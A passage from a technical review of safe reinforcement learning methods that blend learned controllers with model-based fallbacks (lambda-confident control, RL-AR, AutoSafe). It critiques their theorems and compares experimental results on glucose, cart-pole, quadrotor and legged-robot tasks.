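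(1 − λ) × M + O(1/(1 − 2‖H‖ε/σ)) + O(C‖x₀‖).

M is a constant that comes from the fallback, and λ is now the value at which trust settles. The second part grows with the learned controller's error ε, and the third grows with the nonlinearity and the size of the starting state. H is R + BᵀPB, where Q and R are the cost matrices for the state and the action and P comes from the design of the regulator. σ is a lower bound on the eigenvalues of Q and R.

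The first part of the bound almost always counts in full, because λ falls to zero unless the state reaches exactly zero. The bound therefore rarely gets closer to the optimal cost, as it would with more trust in a good controller. With C_F = 2, ρ = 0.9 and σ = 1, M is at least 1,600. A guarantee of at most 1,600 times the optimal cost gives little information about how well the policy works.

The theorem also requires a small ε. With ‖B‖ = 1 and σ = 1, ε must be below 0.25, so at every state the learned action must differ from the optimal one by less than a quarter of the size of the state. A network that performs well near the equilibrium but badly far from it, like the cart-pole controllers that motivated the paper, may fail this condition. This theorem therefore bounds the cost only when the learned controller is nearly optimal, whereas the other guarantees eventual stability even with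 a bad one.

### Cart-pole and vehicle charging

The cart-pole tests used four controllers that others had trained with standard methods (A2C, ARS, PPO and TRPO). The fallback regulator used a model with twice the true masses of the cart and pole. At larger starting angles, the A2C and PPO controllers became unstable, but the adaptive policy still stabilized the pole. Its costs fell between those of the trained controllers and the regulator.

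The team also ran a fixed blend with w = 0.2 from a starting angle of 0.4 radians, about 23 degrees. They plot the size of the state over time but don't give the blend's failure rate. In these tests, each controller could only push left or right with a force of 10, so this blend pushed with 10 when the two agreed and with 6 in the learned controller's direction when they disagreed. At w = 0.5, opposing pushes would cancel and the pole would fall.

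The tested policy differed from the one in the proof. The team dropped the fixed α and capped the learned step at 0.2 so that control would not pass to the fallback too quickly. The proof depends on a minimum reduction at every step. It also assumes a linear fallback, while the one tested had only two outputs and a deliberate offset. The results are evidence that the idea can work, but they do not test the theorem.

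The second test used records from a real garage for electric vehicles. In the simulation, a controller divided up to 6.6 kW among five chargers, earning reward for energy delivered and losing some for unfinished charging and the price of electricity. The learned controller trained on data from May to August 2019. The COVID-19 pandemic then changed when people charged their cars. The morning peak in arrivals flattened, and the change lasted after traffic recovered. The average total rewards were:

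| Test period | Learned controller | Adaptive policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| September to December 2019 | 1601.9 | 1489.3 | −7% |
| February to May 2020 | 765.7 | 839.7 | +10% |
| May to August 2021 | 1540.3 | 1951.2 | +27% |

As one would hope, the policy loses a little performance while the training data still fit and gains a lot once they do not. Li and colleagues describe the first row as a match, but it shows a 7% loss because the weight moves toward the fallback regardless of how well the learned controller does.

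The table does not include the fallback on its own. Since the policy gives the fallback more and more control, the fallback alone might have produced most of the gain in 2021, and the comparison cannot show how much the trust estimate added. New cars also keep arriving, so the residual is nonzero at the origin, which violates an assumption of the theorems. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and take the result as a sign that the policy works even when the assumptions do not hold.

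### Blending something other than actions

The journal version, *Certifying Black-Box Policies With Stability for Nonlinear Control* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), keeps the negative result about simple blends. Shen, Wierman and Qu (2024), two of whom also worked on that paper, then looked for a different quantity to blend. Because the set of stable controllers is not convex, *Combining model-based controller and ML advice via convex reparameterization* describes controllers by other parameters, for which the set is convex.

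Shen and colleagues use disturbance-response control, according to Li (2025) in *Learning-Augmented Control*. Such a controller applies a fixed stabilizing feedback and adds a correction based on past disturbances. In a linear system with a known model, the disturbances do not depend on the controller's actions, so reacting to them cannot create a loop like the one in the matrix example. A mixture of two disturbance-response controllers is also a disturbance-response controller. Shen and colleagues prove that their combination is as stable as model-based control and has regret (extra cost compared with a benchmark) similar to that of the learned controller.

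In a 2025 method, Tongxin Li, the first author of the λ-confident policy, also removed the rule that trust can only fall. The method uses model-predictive control, which plans several steps ahead at every step and executes only the first action of the plan. The planner uses a blend of two disturbance forecasts, one from a learned model and a more cautious nominal one that is often zero. A few steps later, when the true disturbances are known, the method adjusts λ in the direction that would have reduced the error, so λ can rise again after a period of poor forecasts.

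In the linear case without limits on state or action, the resulting action is −Kx plus λ times a correction for the forecast disturbances. The stabilizing feedback −Kx always acts at full strength, and the weight λ scales only the correction. For systems with limits, Li proves that the planner always finds an action that respects them, whatever sequence of weights it receives. The proof relies on the strong assumption that an action that keeps the system within its limits for one possible disturbance does so for all of them.

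The performance guarantee is also much tighter. For linear systems with quadratic costs, and under some further conditions, Li proves an upper bound on the competitive ratio and shows that no policy can improve on it by more than a constant factor. The ratio tends to 1 when forecasts are perfect and stays bounded when they are arbitrarily bad.

In one test, a simulated robot followed a curve for 200 steps. During the middle third, an attack added large errors to the forecasts in two of every five steps. A planner that trusted the forecasts became unstable. With the adaptive weight, λ dropped quickly to almost zero, the cost during the attack stayed close to the regulator's, and the total cost was the lowest of the four methods.

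The method needs forecasts that it can later compare with what actually happened. A trained network that outputs only an action provides no forecasts, and Li leaves that case to future work.

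## A weight network trained to maximize return: RL-AR

Tian and colleagues presented RL-AR (reinforcement learning with adaptive regularization) at NeurIPS 2024. It works with a learned controller that outputs only an action. A small neural network reads the state and outputs the fallback weight w, and training moves w in the direction that raises the critic's estimate of the return. DeepNNCar also learned its weight from reward, but its steering network was already trained, whereas RL-AR trains the learned controller and the weight network together on the real system.

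RL-AR is designed for "single-life" applications, where failure is unacceptable even during training. One example is finding the right drug dose for a new patient. An engineer can build an approximate model from other patients' records, but the new patient may respond differently.

### A planner, a learner and a weight network

The fallback uses model-predictive control. It uses the approximate model to predict the next 20 steps (100 in one task) and finds the sequence of actions that has the lowest predicted cost while keeping every predicted state within the limits. It then proposes the first action in that sequence. The cost is the negative of the reward, so the fallback has the same goal as the learned controller. They disagree mostly because the fallback relies on an inaccurate model and the learned controller starts with no experience.

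A plan that stays within the limits for 20 steps can still end in a state from which the system cannot avoid leaving them. In the temperature example, a planner that looked only one step ahead and was rewarded for heat would go from x = 4 to 5.8, which is within the limit but beyond recovery. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) points out that model-predictive control needs extra conditions to guarantee safety, such as a suitable constraint on the plan's final state. The fallback in RL-AR has a cost on the final state but no such constraint, and Tian and colleagues do not prove a recoverable region for it. RL-AR therefore lacks the proof that Simplex has, even at w = 1.

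The learned controller is trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method whose actor samples each action at random around a mean. The training objective includes a bonus for randomness, which keeps the actor exploring. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because a single critic tends to overestimate the return.

The weight network has two hidden layers, with 128 and 32 units, and outputs a separate weight for each component of the action, which adds a risk. For example, the fallback might propose insulin, which lowers blood glucose, together with glucagon, which raises it, while the learned controller proposes neither. With w = 1 for insulin and w = 0 for glucagon, the patient would get the insulin without the glucagon. The convexity condition that makes a blend safe assumes one weight for the whole action, so it does not cover this case.

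### One update of the weight

Training proceeds as follows:

1. Before the controller touches the real system, the program trains the weight network to output at least 0.999 in every state.
2. At each step, both controllers propose an action and the system executes the blend.
3. The program stores the state, the executed action, the reward, the next state and the fallback's proposal. Storing the proposal means that it has to solve the planning problem only once per step.
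4. It draws 256 stored steps at random and updates the critics.
5. It updates the actor to raise the critics' estimate for the learned action, as if w were 0.
6. It updates the weight network to raise the lower of the two critics' estimates for the blended action.

The last update uses the gradient of the critic's estimate with respect to w. For a single action, this is

(slope of the estimate with respect to the action) × (fallback action − learned action).

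In the temperature example at x = 4, the fallback proposes −1, the learned controller proposes +1 and w is 0.9, so the executed action is −0.8. If the critic's estimate rises by 3 per unit of action (an invented figure), the gradient with respect to w is 3 × (−1 − 1) = −6. With a step size of 0.01, one step lowers w by 0.06 to 0.84 and raises the action to −0.68. If the slope stays at 3, w reaches 0.36 after nine steps. This is below the minimum of 0.4 required at x = 4, so the next state is 5.08 and the fallback can no longer recover it.

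The update rule does not use the limit or the recoverable region. If the critic had learned a penalty for overheating, the slope might be −3, and the same step would raise w from 0.9 to 0.96. Safety therefore depends on the critic's slope having the right sign.

In practice the weight w changes slowly because its learning rate is 0.000005, 60 times smaller than the actor's and 200 times smaller than the critics'. This gives the critics time to correct early errors before w has moved far. The low learning rate may explain more of RL-AR's safety in tests than any of its theorems, none of which includes it.

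### What the theorems establish

For a given starting state, Tian and colleagues' bound on the difference in return between the blend and the fallback is

|S| × ((1 − γ)L_R + γL_P R_max)/(1 − γ)² × (1 − w)Δa.

Here |S| is the number of possible states, Δa is the distance between the two proposed actions and R_max is the largest possible reward. L_R and L_P limit how quickly the reward and the transition probabilities change with the action. The bound shrinks to zero as w approaches 1, but with γ = 0.99 the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000. For a system with 1,000 states, w = 0.999 and Δa, R_max, L_R and L_P all equal to 1, the bound is 10,000. With rewards between −1 and 1, returns lie between −100 and 100, so two returns can differ by at most 200. The bound therefore gives no useful guarantee in this example, even at the weight with which training starts, and for a system with continuous states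 it is infinite.

The bound does not need the factor |S|. The proof multiplies the largest entry in a row of a matrix by a sum over all states. The entries in each row add up to 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying this row sum by the largest difference at any single state gives a bound without |S|. In the example, the new bound is 10 at w = 0.999 and 1,000 at w = 0.9, so it would still be informative only at the beginning of training.

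The theorem also uses only the weight at the starting state, but the return depends on every state that follows. Suppose that in the temperature example w is 1 at x = 4 and 0 at x = 3.8. The theorem then implies that the blend and the fallback have the same return from x = 4, but the blend cools to 3.8 and gives full control to the learned controller, which heats the process to 5.56, and the process is lost. A correct version needs the largest value of 1 − w over all the states the system can reach. L_P is also infinite in a deterministic system with continuous states, because even a tiny change in the action can make a different next state certain.

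The next theorem shows that updating the weight never lowers the return from any state. It covers the tabular case, where each state has its own weight that can be changed without affecting the others. It also requires an exact critic for the blend, but the algorithm's critics are trained with the next action taken from the actor, so they estimate the return when the learned controller acts alone from the next step onward. At w = 0.999, almost all of the real next action comes from the fallback. Tian and colleagues report that with neural networks, the return does not rise at every update. Even if it did, the controller would not necessarily be safer, because in the temperature example without a penalty, the return would rise as w fell to 0.

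The last result is that w converges to 0 and the blended controller converges to the best possible one, assuming that the learned controller converges to a unique optimum. Given that assumption, the result follows almost immediately, because giving any weight to a suboptimal fallback would pull the action away from the best one. To support the assumption, Tian and colleagues cite an earlier convergence proof for SAC, which also covers only the tabular case.

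*Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes RL-AR as an algorithm for safe training and deployment that converges to the optimal policy. The theorems support convergence under the assumptions above, but they don't support safety because none of them bounds the probability of breaking a limit.

### Four simulated systems with wrong models

The case for safety therefore rests on experiments. Tian and colleagues used four simulated systems whose true parameters differed from those in the fallback's model:

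| Task | What the controller does | True parameters compared with the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose | Doses insulin after a meal | Insulin's effect fades 65% more slowly; insulin leaves the blood 29% more slowly |
| BiGlucose | Doses insulin and glucagon | Several values 65% to 88% lower, one four times as high |
| Chemical reactor | Sets feed and heat flow to hold a concentration | Two values 5% and 10% higher |
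| Cart-pole | Balances a pole | Cart 20% lighter, pole three times as heavy and 20% longer |

BiGlucose is the hardest to model. It has 12 internal variables, and the controller can observe only one of them. In the reactor, the 5% change slows one of the reactions by about 70% at 130 °C because it is in an exponent.

The comparison included SAC without a fallback and residual policy learning, which adds a learned correction to the fallback's action. It also included two methods that have to observe failures to learn what is unsafe. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) limits an estimated safety cost, while SEditor trains a second network to modify unsafe actions. An episode ended as a failure when the system passed a limit. The average numbers of failures in the first 100 training episodes, over five runs, were:

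| Method | Glucose | BiGlucose | Reactor | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-AR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fallback alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SAC | 19.0 | 59.4 | 99.2 | 93.6 |
| Residual policy learning | 7.8 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| CPO | 8.0 | 72.4 | 100.0 | 21.8 |
| SEditor | 6.8 | 74.6 | 97.2 | 17.4 |

RL-AR had access to the approximate model through its fallback, so Tian and colleagues also pretrained SAC, CPO and SEditor in a simulator built from that model. Pretraining reduced failures for all three, but eliminated them only for SEditor on the Glucose task.

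RL-AR had no failures in 500 episodes per task, a better record than the other learning methods. The fallback alone did not fail either, and it supplied 99.9% of the action at the start of training. The result shows that handing control to the learner did not add failures in these episodes. Even if all 500 episodes were independent, zero observed failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6% at the 95% confidence level.

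The glucose limits, 10 and 1,000 mg/dL, are also very loose. The artificial pancreas in the Neural Simplex tests was meant to keep glucose between 72 and 198 mg/dL (4 to 11 mmol/L). A patient at 40 mg/dL would be in serious danger, but in the RL-AR test the episode would continue, with a reward of about −7.5 for that step. So the failure counts do not show whether glucose stayed within a medically safe range.

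The evidence on performance is stronger. After training, RL-AR earned higher returns than its fallback and regulated faster, with less oscillation. It matched SAC on cart-pole and beat it on the other three tasks. Its return fell below the fallback's in a few early episodes on the reactor and cart-pole tasks. Tian and colleagues think this may be because the critic overestimated the return in some states.

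They also tried replacing parts of the method on the Glucose task. With a single weight for all states, w fell to 0 after about as many steps as with the weight network, but the return was less steady. When they replaced the learner with TD3, which is similar but has no bonus for randomness, RL-AR learned more slowly and reached a lower return. The bonus may help because blending suppresses exploration. At w = 0.999, the random variation in the executed action is a thousandth of that in the learner's action.

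In a fifth task, acrobot, failure means running out of time, unlike in the other four. A two-link arm hangs from a fixed point and must swing its free end above a target height within 400 steps, using torque only at the joint between the links. This time limit is hard to write as a constraint for the fallback, but RL-AR succeeded from the first episode, even with a model in which one link was about 10% too short. It reached a return similar to SAC's.

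Computing time should not be a problem for the glucose and reactor tasks, where a control step represents minutes. On cart-pole, one step, including the network updates, took 0.0206 seconds on average, slightly longer than the 0.02-second control period. A real cart-pole would need faster hardware or have to run the updates separately.

### When the fallback causes the failures

In another test on the Glucose task, Tian and colleagues varied how quickly insulin's effect fades and how quickly insulin leaves the blood. Failures occurred only when both rates were at most 37.5% of the values in the fallback's model. For the patient in the main test, the first rate is 35% of the model's value and the second is 71%, so only the first is within that range.

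According to Tian and colleagues, the fallback caused all of these failures because its model was misleading. The weight w fell quickly when the fallback did badly, and RL-AR recovered as the learned controller took over. It fell more slowly when the fallback did well. Training the weight for return lets RL-AR move away from a bad fallback, although in these tests it did so only after failures had occurred. A Simplex gate has no remedy for a wrong fallback model, because it relies on the fallback whenever the state nears the edge of the recoverable region.

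### A penalty the critic may never see

The same freedom is dangerous when the fallback is right and the critic is wrong. A large penalty for failure is the obvious defense, because it makes unsafe behavior reduce the return. Massiani and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, there is a finite penalty above which the optimal controller is safe wherever safety is possible. However, it is often impossible to compute that threshold, and the result applies to the exact optimum, whereas RL-AR must be safe while it is still learning.

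*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) gives a formula for a sufficient penalty. If a failed system receives a reward of −C at every later step, the optimal controller takes only safe actions when

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

Here r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest ordinary rewards, and H is the number of steps within which a lost state must lead to failure. In RL-AR's Glucose task, ordinary rewards range from about −36 to 0. The penalty is a one-time 100,000, equivalent to C = 1,000 per step at γ = 0.99. That is enough if every lost state leads to failure within about 330 steps, or 55 hours. The formula assumes that the controller observes the full state. The Glucose task violates this assumption because the controller cannot measure insulin, but the penalty seems amply large.

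The greater difficulty is that the critic has to learn about the penalty from experience. RL-AR had no failures in its first 100 episodes, so none of the steps stored from them contained the penalty. Safer training therefore gives the critic less data on the consequences of failure. In the glucose tasks, the ordinary reward provides some warning because it falls steadily as glucose drops. On the reactor task, the reward within the limits depends only on the concentration of the product, so a step at 199 °C, just below the 200 °C limit, can earn the same reward as one at 130 °C. Unless its training data include a failure, the critic has little basis for assigning a higher value to the fallback's more cautious temperature control. Neural Simplex avoids this by simulating unsafe proposals and training on the simulated penalty, and RL-AR could do the same with its approximate model.

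The critic must also estimate the value of actions that the system has hardly tried. In *MAD-TD*, Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024) measured how accurately a critic does this for a simulated walking dog. They set aside 5% of the recorded steps, returned the simulator to those states and executed the action that the current actor would choose. The critic's error was larger on these actions than on the recorded ones, even though the method used the lower of two critics' estimates, as RL-AR does. The gap appeared with one update per step, and the overestimates grew with more updates. Early overestimates also took a long time to disappear.

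RL-AR could be more exposed to this problem, because at first the system executes almost none of the learner's proposed actions, yet the critics still use them to value the next state. In the CHEQ tests with a deliberately bad baseline, a learner that trained on executed actions without the weight as an input diverged in this phase. RL-AR trains its learner in the same way, although its baseline is much better. While w is close to 1, the damage is limited because the weight update uses the critic's slope near executed actions, where it is more likely to be right than near the learner's own proposals. The slope still depends on the critic's estimates for later states.

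### Rarely visited states

Tian and colleagues respond to the concern about overestimates by arguing that the fallback stays in control in rarely visited states, where the critic may overestimate. The weight w starts near 1 everywhere, and each update uses randomly drawn stored steps. Frequently visited states, where the critic is accurate, therefore influence w more than rare ones, and w should stay high where visits are rare.

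This would work if every state had its own weight. A neural network shares its parameters between states, so an update for a common state can also change the weight in a state the system has never visited. Suppose the gate for the temperature example were simply

w = b + m|x|, kept between 0 and 1,

with b = 1 and m = 0 at the start. The process stays at |x| = 0.5, and the critic correctly prefers the learned controller there. Gradient ascent lowers m by half as much as b, because |x| is 0.5. Once b has fallen to 0.6, m is −0.2 and w is 0.5 at the visited state. At x = 4 the formula gives −0.2, so w is 0. The fallback has lost all its authority in a state where the process needs at least 0.4, without a single observation from that state.

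A larger network could learn to keep w high at x = 4, but its training objective does not require this. Tian and colleagues plot the weight during training and show that it varies between states, but they do not compare common states with rare ones. Their reply therefore describes a plausible tendency that they have not tested. The critic can also be misleading in a common state if the stored actions there are all close to the fallback's.

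Even if the reply holds early in training, the protection is temporary. Under the convergence theorem, w should reach 0 in every state, and it did in the Glucose experiment. The learned controller then acts alone, with no fallback for an unusual meal or a faulty sensor. Cao and colleagues, who retested the method under the name AdaLam, report that violations rose sharply as the weight fell.

Other designs keep the fallback permanently. *A Hybrid End-to-End and Modular Control Architecture Toward Safe Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) also combines SAC with model-predictive control, to steer a car. A single coefficient λ gives the learned controller a share of λ/(1 + λ), so the fallback's weight is w = 1/(1 + λ), which never reaches 0. (In CORE-RL, λ/(1 + λ) is the fallback's share.) *SafeExplorer* (2026) trains walking robots in simulation with a recovery controller that takes over in unsafe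 states. On a model of the four-legged Go1 robot, this controller was still slightly active after 16 million training steps, and the paper attributes the limited falls to its continued availability. The paper claims only to reduce falls during training, and recommends learning from recorded data where no fall is acceptable.

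## AutoSafe: a trained weight tied to the safety margin

RL-AR's weight network can output any weight in any state, so it can remove the fallback close to a limit. AutoSafe, which Cao and colleagues presented in June 2026, restricts the weight to a fixed function of the safety margin with a single trained parameter. The weight always reaches 1 at the edge of the recoverable region. Lui Sha, who developed Simplex, co-wrote the paper, and the design reuses the linear fallback u = Fs and the safety margin 1 − sᵀPs from the Simplex pendulum. The learned controller trains with SAC, as in RL-AR.

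### The smallest weight for a given risk

Cao and colleagues start from a chance constraint, which limits the probability of a bad outcome. SAC's actions are random, so the resulting safety margin is random too. The constraint requires the probability of a negative margin to be at most δ.

Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the margin under the learned action, and let M be the margin under the fallback's action. Suppose the margin changes linearly between the two actions. Under the blend, its mean is then (1 − w)μ + wM. Its standard deviation is (1 − w)σ, because the fallback adds no randomness. For Gaussian variables and others with similarly thin tails, the constraint holds if the mean is at least β standard deviations above zero, where β = √(2 ln(1/δ)). This gives

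(1 − w)(μ − βσ) + wM ≥ 0.

Write L for μ − βσ, the learned action's margin after an allowance for noise. If L is zero or more, the gate can set w = 0. Otherwise, the smallest sufficient weight is

w = −L/(M − L).

The numerator is the learned action's shortfall, and the denominator is the improvement from switching fully to the fallback. Without noise, the ratio is the bound from the convexity condition for a safe blend.

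In the temperature example, let the margin be 5 minus the size of the next deviation. At x = 4, suppose the learned action averages +0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The next state then averages 5.5, so μ is −0.5. The fallback leads to 3.8, so M is 1.2. Without noise, w would be 0.29. For a risk of 1%, β is 3.03, L is −0.80 and w rises to 0.40.

If the margin is only approximately linear, with an error of at most ε, the right-hand side of the inequality rises from 0 to 2(1 + β)ε. In the example, an error of 0.1 doubles the required weight to 0.80, and with an error of 0.15 no weight is enough. The formula therefore needs a good local model of how actions affect the margin.

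As δ approaches zero, β grows without limit and w approaches 1. A designer who reduces the tolerated risk to zero towards the edge of the recoverable region therefore gives the fallback full control there.

### The rule AutoSafe uses

AutoSafe does not compute this weight while it runs, because Cao and colleagues consider online estimates of σ and β unreliable. They keep the general shape and use

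w = (exp(p(1 − m)) − 1)/(exp(p) − 1).

Here m is the safety margin, scaled so that it is 1 well inside the recoverable region and 0 at the edge. The designer can also set a threshold, so that m reaches 0 before the edge. The sharpness p, between 1 and 25, comes from an extra output of the actor network and can differ between states. For some values of m and p, the rule gives these weights:

| Margin m | p = 1 | p = 10 | p = 25 |
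|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.007 | 0.000004 |
| 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.0006 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With p = 1, the fallback takes over gradually across the whole region. With p = 25, it has less than half the control until m falls below 0.03, so the blend is almost a hard switch. The fallback's weight can therefore be low just inside the edge, even though it is guaranteed to be 1 at the edge itself.

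The rule's weight does not depend on the proposed action, unlike the original formula's. In the temperature example, m = 1 − |x|/5, which is 0.2 at x = 4. There the rule gives w = 0.71 for p = 1 and 0.007 for p = 25, whether the learned controller proposes heating or cooling. The original formula gives 0.40 for heating and 0 for cooling.

Still, a weight that follows the margin has a clear advantage over a constant one. *A Hybrid End-to-End and Modular Control Architecture Toward Safe Vehicle Lateral Control* uses the same weight in every state. Its author tried eight values of λ on an ordinary steering task, where more learned control always scored better, and settled on λ = 12, or w = 0.08. The blend's root-mean-square error was 1.71 cm, against 1.67 cm for SAC alone and 2.83 cm for model-predictive control alone. In 125 simulated runs from different starting positions, SAC alone and the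 blend went more than 1 m off the path in the same 3 runs, and model-predictive control never did. At this weight, the fallback can contribute at most 0.03 radians of steering, while the learned controller can steer by almost 0.4 radians in the wrong direction. The paper proposes lowering λ when sensors or messages from other vehicles indicate unfamiliar conditions, but does not test this.

### How training moves the sharpness

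The actor is trained on the critic's estimate for the executed action, which depends on p through w. The gradient with respect to p is therefore RL-AR's gradient with respect to w, multiplied by the derivative of w with respect to p. Raising p lowers w everywhere inside the region, so this derivative is negative, and it is −0.092 at x = 4 and p = 1. The gradient with respect to w was −6 in the RL-AR example, so the gradient with respect to p is −6 × (−0.092) = +0.55. Training therefore raises p, which lowers the fallback's weight. Once p passes 4.5, w is below the 0.4 needed at x = 4, and the next state is beyond recovery. If the critic had learned to penalize overheating, p would fall towards 1 instead.

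AutoSafe thus depends on its critic, as RL-AR does, but its critic suits the task better because it estimates the return of the blend. RL-AR's critics estimate the return as if the learned controller acted alone from the next step onward. AutoSafe's formula also limits the damage from a wrong p, but only close to the edge.

Blending multiplies the variance of the exploration noise by (1 − w)², so 17% of the variance remains at w = 0.59 and 1% at w = 0.9. Random actions therefore do less harm near the edge, but the learner finds out less about what its own actions would do there.

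SAC's bonus for randomness also favors a high p, even when the critic assigns the same value to both controllers. AutoSafe computes the bonus from the executed action, and blending changes that action's entropy, the measure of randomness that SAC rewards, by ln(1 − w) per component. At w = 0.9, entropy falls by 2.3 per component.

Cao and colleagues also raised p on fixed linear and exponential schedules. On every task except the quadrotor, these schedules did about as well as training p, so most of the benefit on those tasks seems to come from the shape of the rule. But the trained values of p differed considerably between tasks, so a good schedule would be hard to choose in advance.

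### A gap between one sample and the next

In continuous time, the state can't leave the recoverable region without crossing its edge. At the edge, w is 1, so the fallback has full control and drives the state back inside. This argument holds for any p, as long as the fallback's model is correct.

A digital controller measures the state, picks an action and holds it until the next sample, so the state can cross the edge between samples. In the temperature example at x = 4.9, the margin m is 0.02. With p = 10, the weight w is 0.82, and a learned action of +1 takes x to 5.24, which is beyond recovery. The blend in this example is safe in every state only if p stays below about 2.8, but training can raise p to 25.

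This is a known problem for safety conditions derived in continuous time. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) adds a "controller margin" to such a condition. The margin bounds the error that can arise between samples. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) leaves the safe set unchanged and proves a weaker result, that the state stays in a slightly larger set if the error from holding the action is small enough. That may be acceptable if the original set lies well within the limits, but it would not be for the Simplex pendulum's ellipsoid, which touches every limit.

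A large enough threshold closes the gap, as in the shrunken regions that *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes. In the temperature example, a threshold of one third of the full margin gives the fallback full control from x = 3.33, which makes the process safe for every p.

A gate can also check the proposed action, as the Simplex monitor does. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) requires a hard switch to fall back if the action could lead to an unsafe state during the control period or an unrecoverable state at its end. The monitor uses a barrier certificate, a function that is positive inside a set of states from which the fallback is safe. It predicts the function's value one period ahead with a Taylor expansion and subtracts the largest possible error. The fallback takes over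 if the result is zero or negative, or if the state is close enough to an operating limit to pass it within the period.

Cao and colleagues allow for a monitor of this kind, which would set w = 1 when it predicts a violation under the proposed action, but their experiments use a margin that depends only on the current state. The fallback and its region also come from a linear model that omits the nonlinear part of the dynamics, so the certificate holds for a real quadrotor only to the extent that this model is accurate.

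### Four simulated tasks and the AdaLam retest

Cao and colleagues tested AutoSafe on four simulated systems, with five training runs for each method:

- A cart-pole must balance its pole at a target position while the cart stays within 0.5 m of the center and the pole within 45 degrees of upright.
- The glucose task is the one from the RL-AR paper, with the same loose limits.
- A quadrotor with 12 state variables and four thrust commands must fly to a target 1.7 m away.
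- A four-legged robot must pick up and deliver a virtual package on uneven ground while its body stays between 0.16 and 0.8 m high.

The table gives the average return, followed by the average number of safety violations per training run. "AdaLam" is the paper's name for RL-AR, "residual" means residual policy learning, and the barrier filter is the optimization-based alternative to a weight.

| Method | Cart-pole | Glucose | Quadrotor | Four-legged robot |
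|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSafe | 477.7 / 0 | −131.2 / 0 | 740.8 / 0 | 2,015.2 / 0 |
| Simplex | 384.5 / 0 | −124.0 / 0 | 17.5 / 50.0 | 1,880.5 / 0.2 |
| AdaLam | 473.7 / 39.8 | −384.1 / 0 | 88.8 / 47,149.6 | 477.4 / 960.6 |
| Residual | 477.6 / 16.4 | −503.3 / 47.8 | 0.4 / 1,258.8 | 1,493.5 / 522.6 |
| Barrier filter | 448.2 / 43.8 | −143.4 / 13.4 | 132.4 / 876.6 | 12.9 / 17,502.0 |
| SAC alone | 478.6 / 74.4 | −155.0 / 24.4 | 0.6 / 2,437.2 | 601.5 / 1,895.6 |

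AutoSafe is the only method with no violations on any task, and its advantage in return is largest on the quadrotor. The barrier filter is a weak baseline here. Cao and colleagues report that its optimization problem often had no solution near the boundary and that more tuning might have helped.

AdaLam had 47,149.6 violations on the quadrotor, about one in every 21 training steps. Cao and colleagues attribute them to training the weight only for performance, which lets the fallback lose influence before the learned controller is safe. In a separate comparison, they found that starting with a weight near 1 kept the systems safe, but on the harder tasks a trained weight left too little exploration for the controller to improve much. When they lowered the weight on a schedule instead, frequent violations filled the training data with uninformative failures.

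Results varied widely between runs. On the quadrotor, the standard deviation of AdaLam's violations was 49,797.1, larger than the mean. On cart-pole it was 89.0, the largest value possible for five runs with a mean of 39.8, so one run had all 199 violations. The same calculation for AdaLam's quadrotor returns shows that one run produced nearly all of the total.

The retest may also understate how well RL-AR performs. Tian and colleagues found that RL-AR outperformed SAC on the glucose task, but in the retest RL-AR earned −384.1 and SAC earned −155.0. If AdaLam used the same fallback as AutoSafe, a poor fallback cannot be the reason, since that fallback earns between −142 and −130 on its own. A blend that does much worse than either of its parts suggests a problem in training or implementation.

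### What the threshold buys

The zeros in AutoSafe's row depend on the threshold. Cao and colleagues repeated the tests with five settings, from 0, where full fallback begins only at the edge of the region, to 1, where the fallback always has full control. Neither AutoSafe nor Simplex had any violations on cart-pole or glucose at any setting. On the other two tasks, the returns and violations were:

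| Threshold | Quadrotor, AutoSafe | Quadrotor, Simplex | Four-legged robot, AutoSafe | Four-legged robot, Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 498.0 / 1.0 | 142.9 / 53.6 | 3,484.7 / 1.0 | 1,558.6 / 1.4 |
| 0.25 | 564.0 / 0.2 | 13.9 / 30.4 | 2,549.6 / 0.6 | 2,072.8 / 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 740.8 / 0 | 17.5 / 50.0 | 2,015.2 / 0 | 1,880.5 / 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 693.8 / 0 | 22.7 / 0 | 1,479.2 / 0 | 1,969.6 / 0 |
| 1 | 9.9 / 0 | 11.2 / 0 | 1,416.6 / 0 | 1,416.6 / 0 |

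The paper gives 0 as the default threshold, but its main results for the quadrotor and the four-legged robot match the rows for a threshold of 0.5. With a threshold of 0, AutoSafe averaged one violation per run on both tasks. For the quadrotor, that is one in about five and a half hours of simulated flight. This is far better than the other methods, but a hard constraint allows no violations.

The violations could come from the gap between samples, the linear model or both, and the experiments do not separate these causes. Simplex's 50 violations on the quadrotor at a threshold of 0.5 suggest that at least one of them matters, because either a single learned action took the drone across half of the safety margin and out of the region, or the fallback failed to hold it inside.

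On the four-legged robot, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.5 cut violations from one per run to zero, but it also reduced AutoSafe's return by 42%. On the quadrotor, raising the threshold increased the return by almost half, so greater safety does not always reduce performance. A designer who chooses the threshold by counting violations at several settings, as in this table, has to do so in simulation. Zero violations in five runs are also compatible with a true average of up to 0.6 per run at the 95% confidence level.

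Among the settings without violations, the best return on the four-legged robot is 2,015.2 for AutoSafe and 1,969.6 for Simplex, a small difference relative to the standard deviations of 757.7 and 427.4. On the quadrotor, AutoSafe's best return is still much higher, at 740.8 compared with 22.7 for Simplex.

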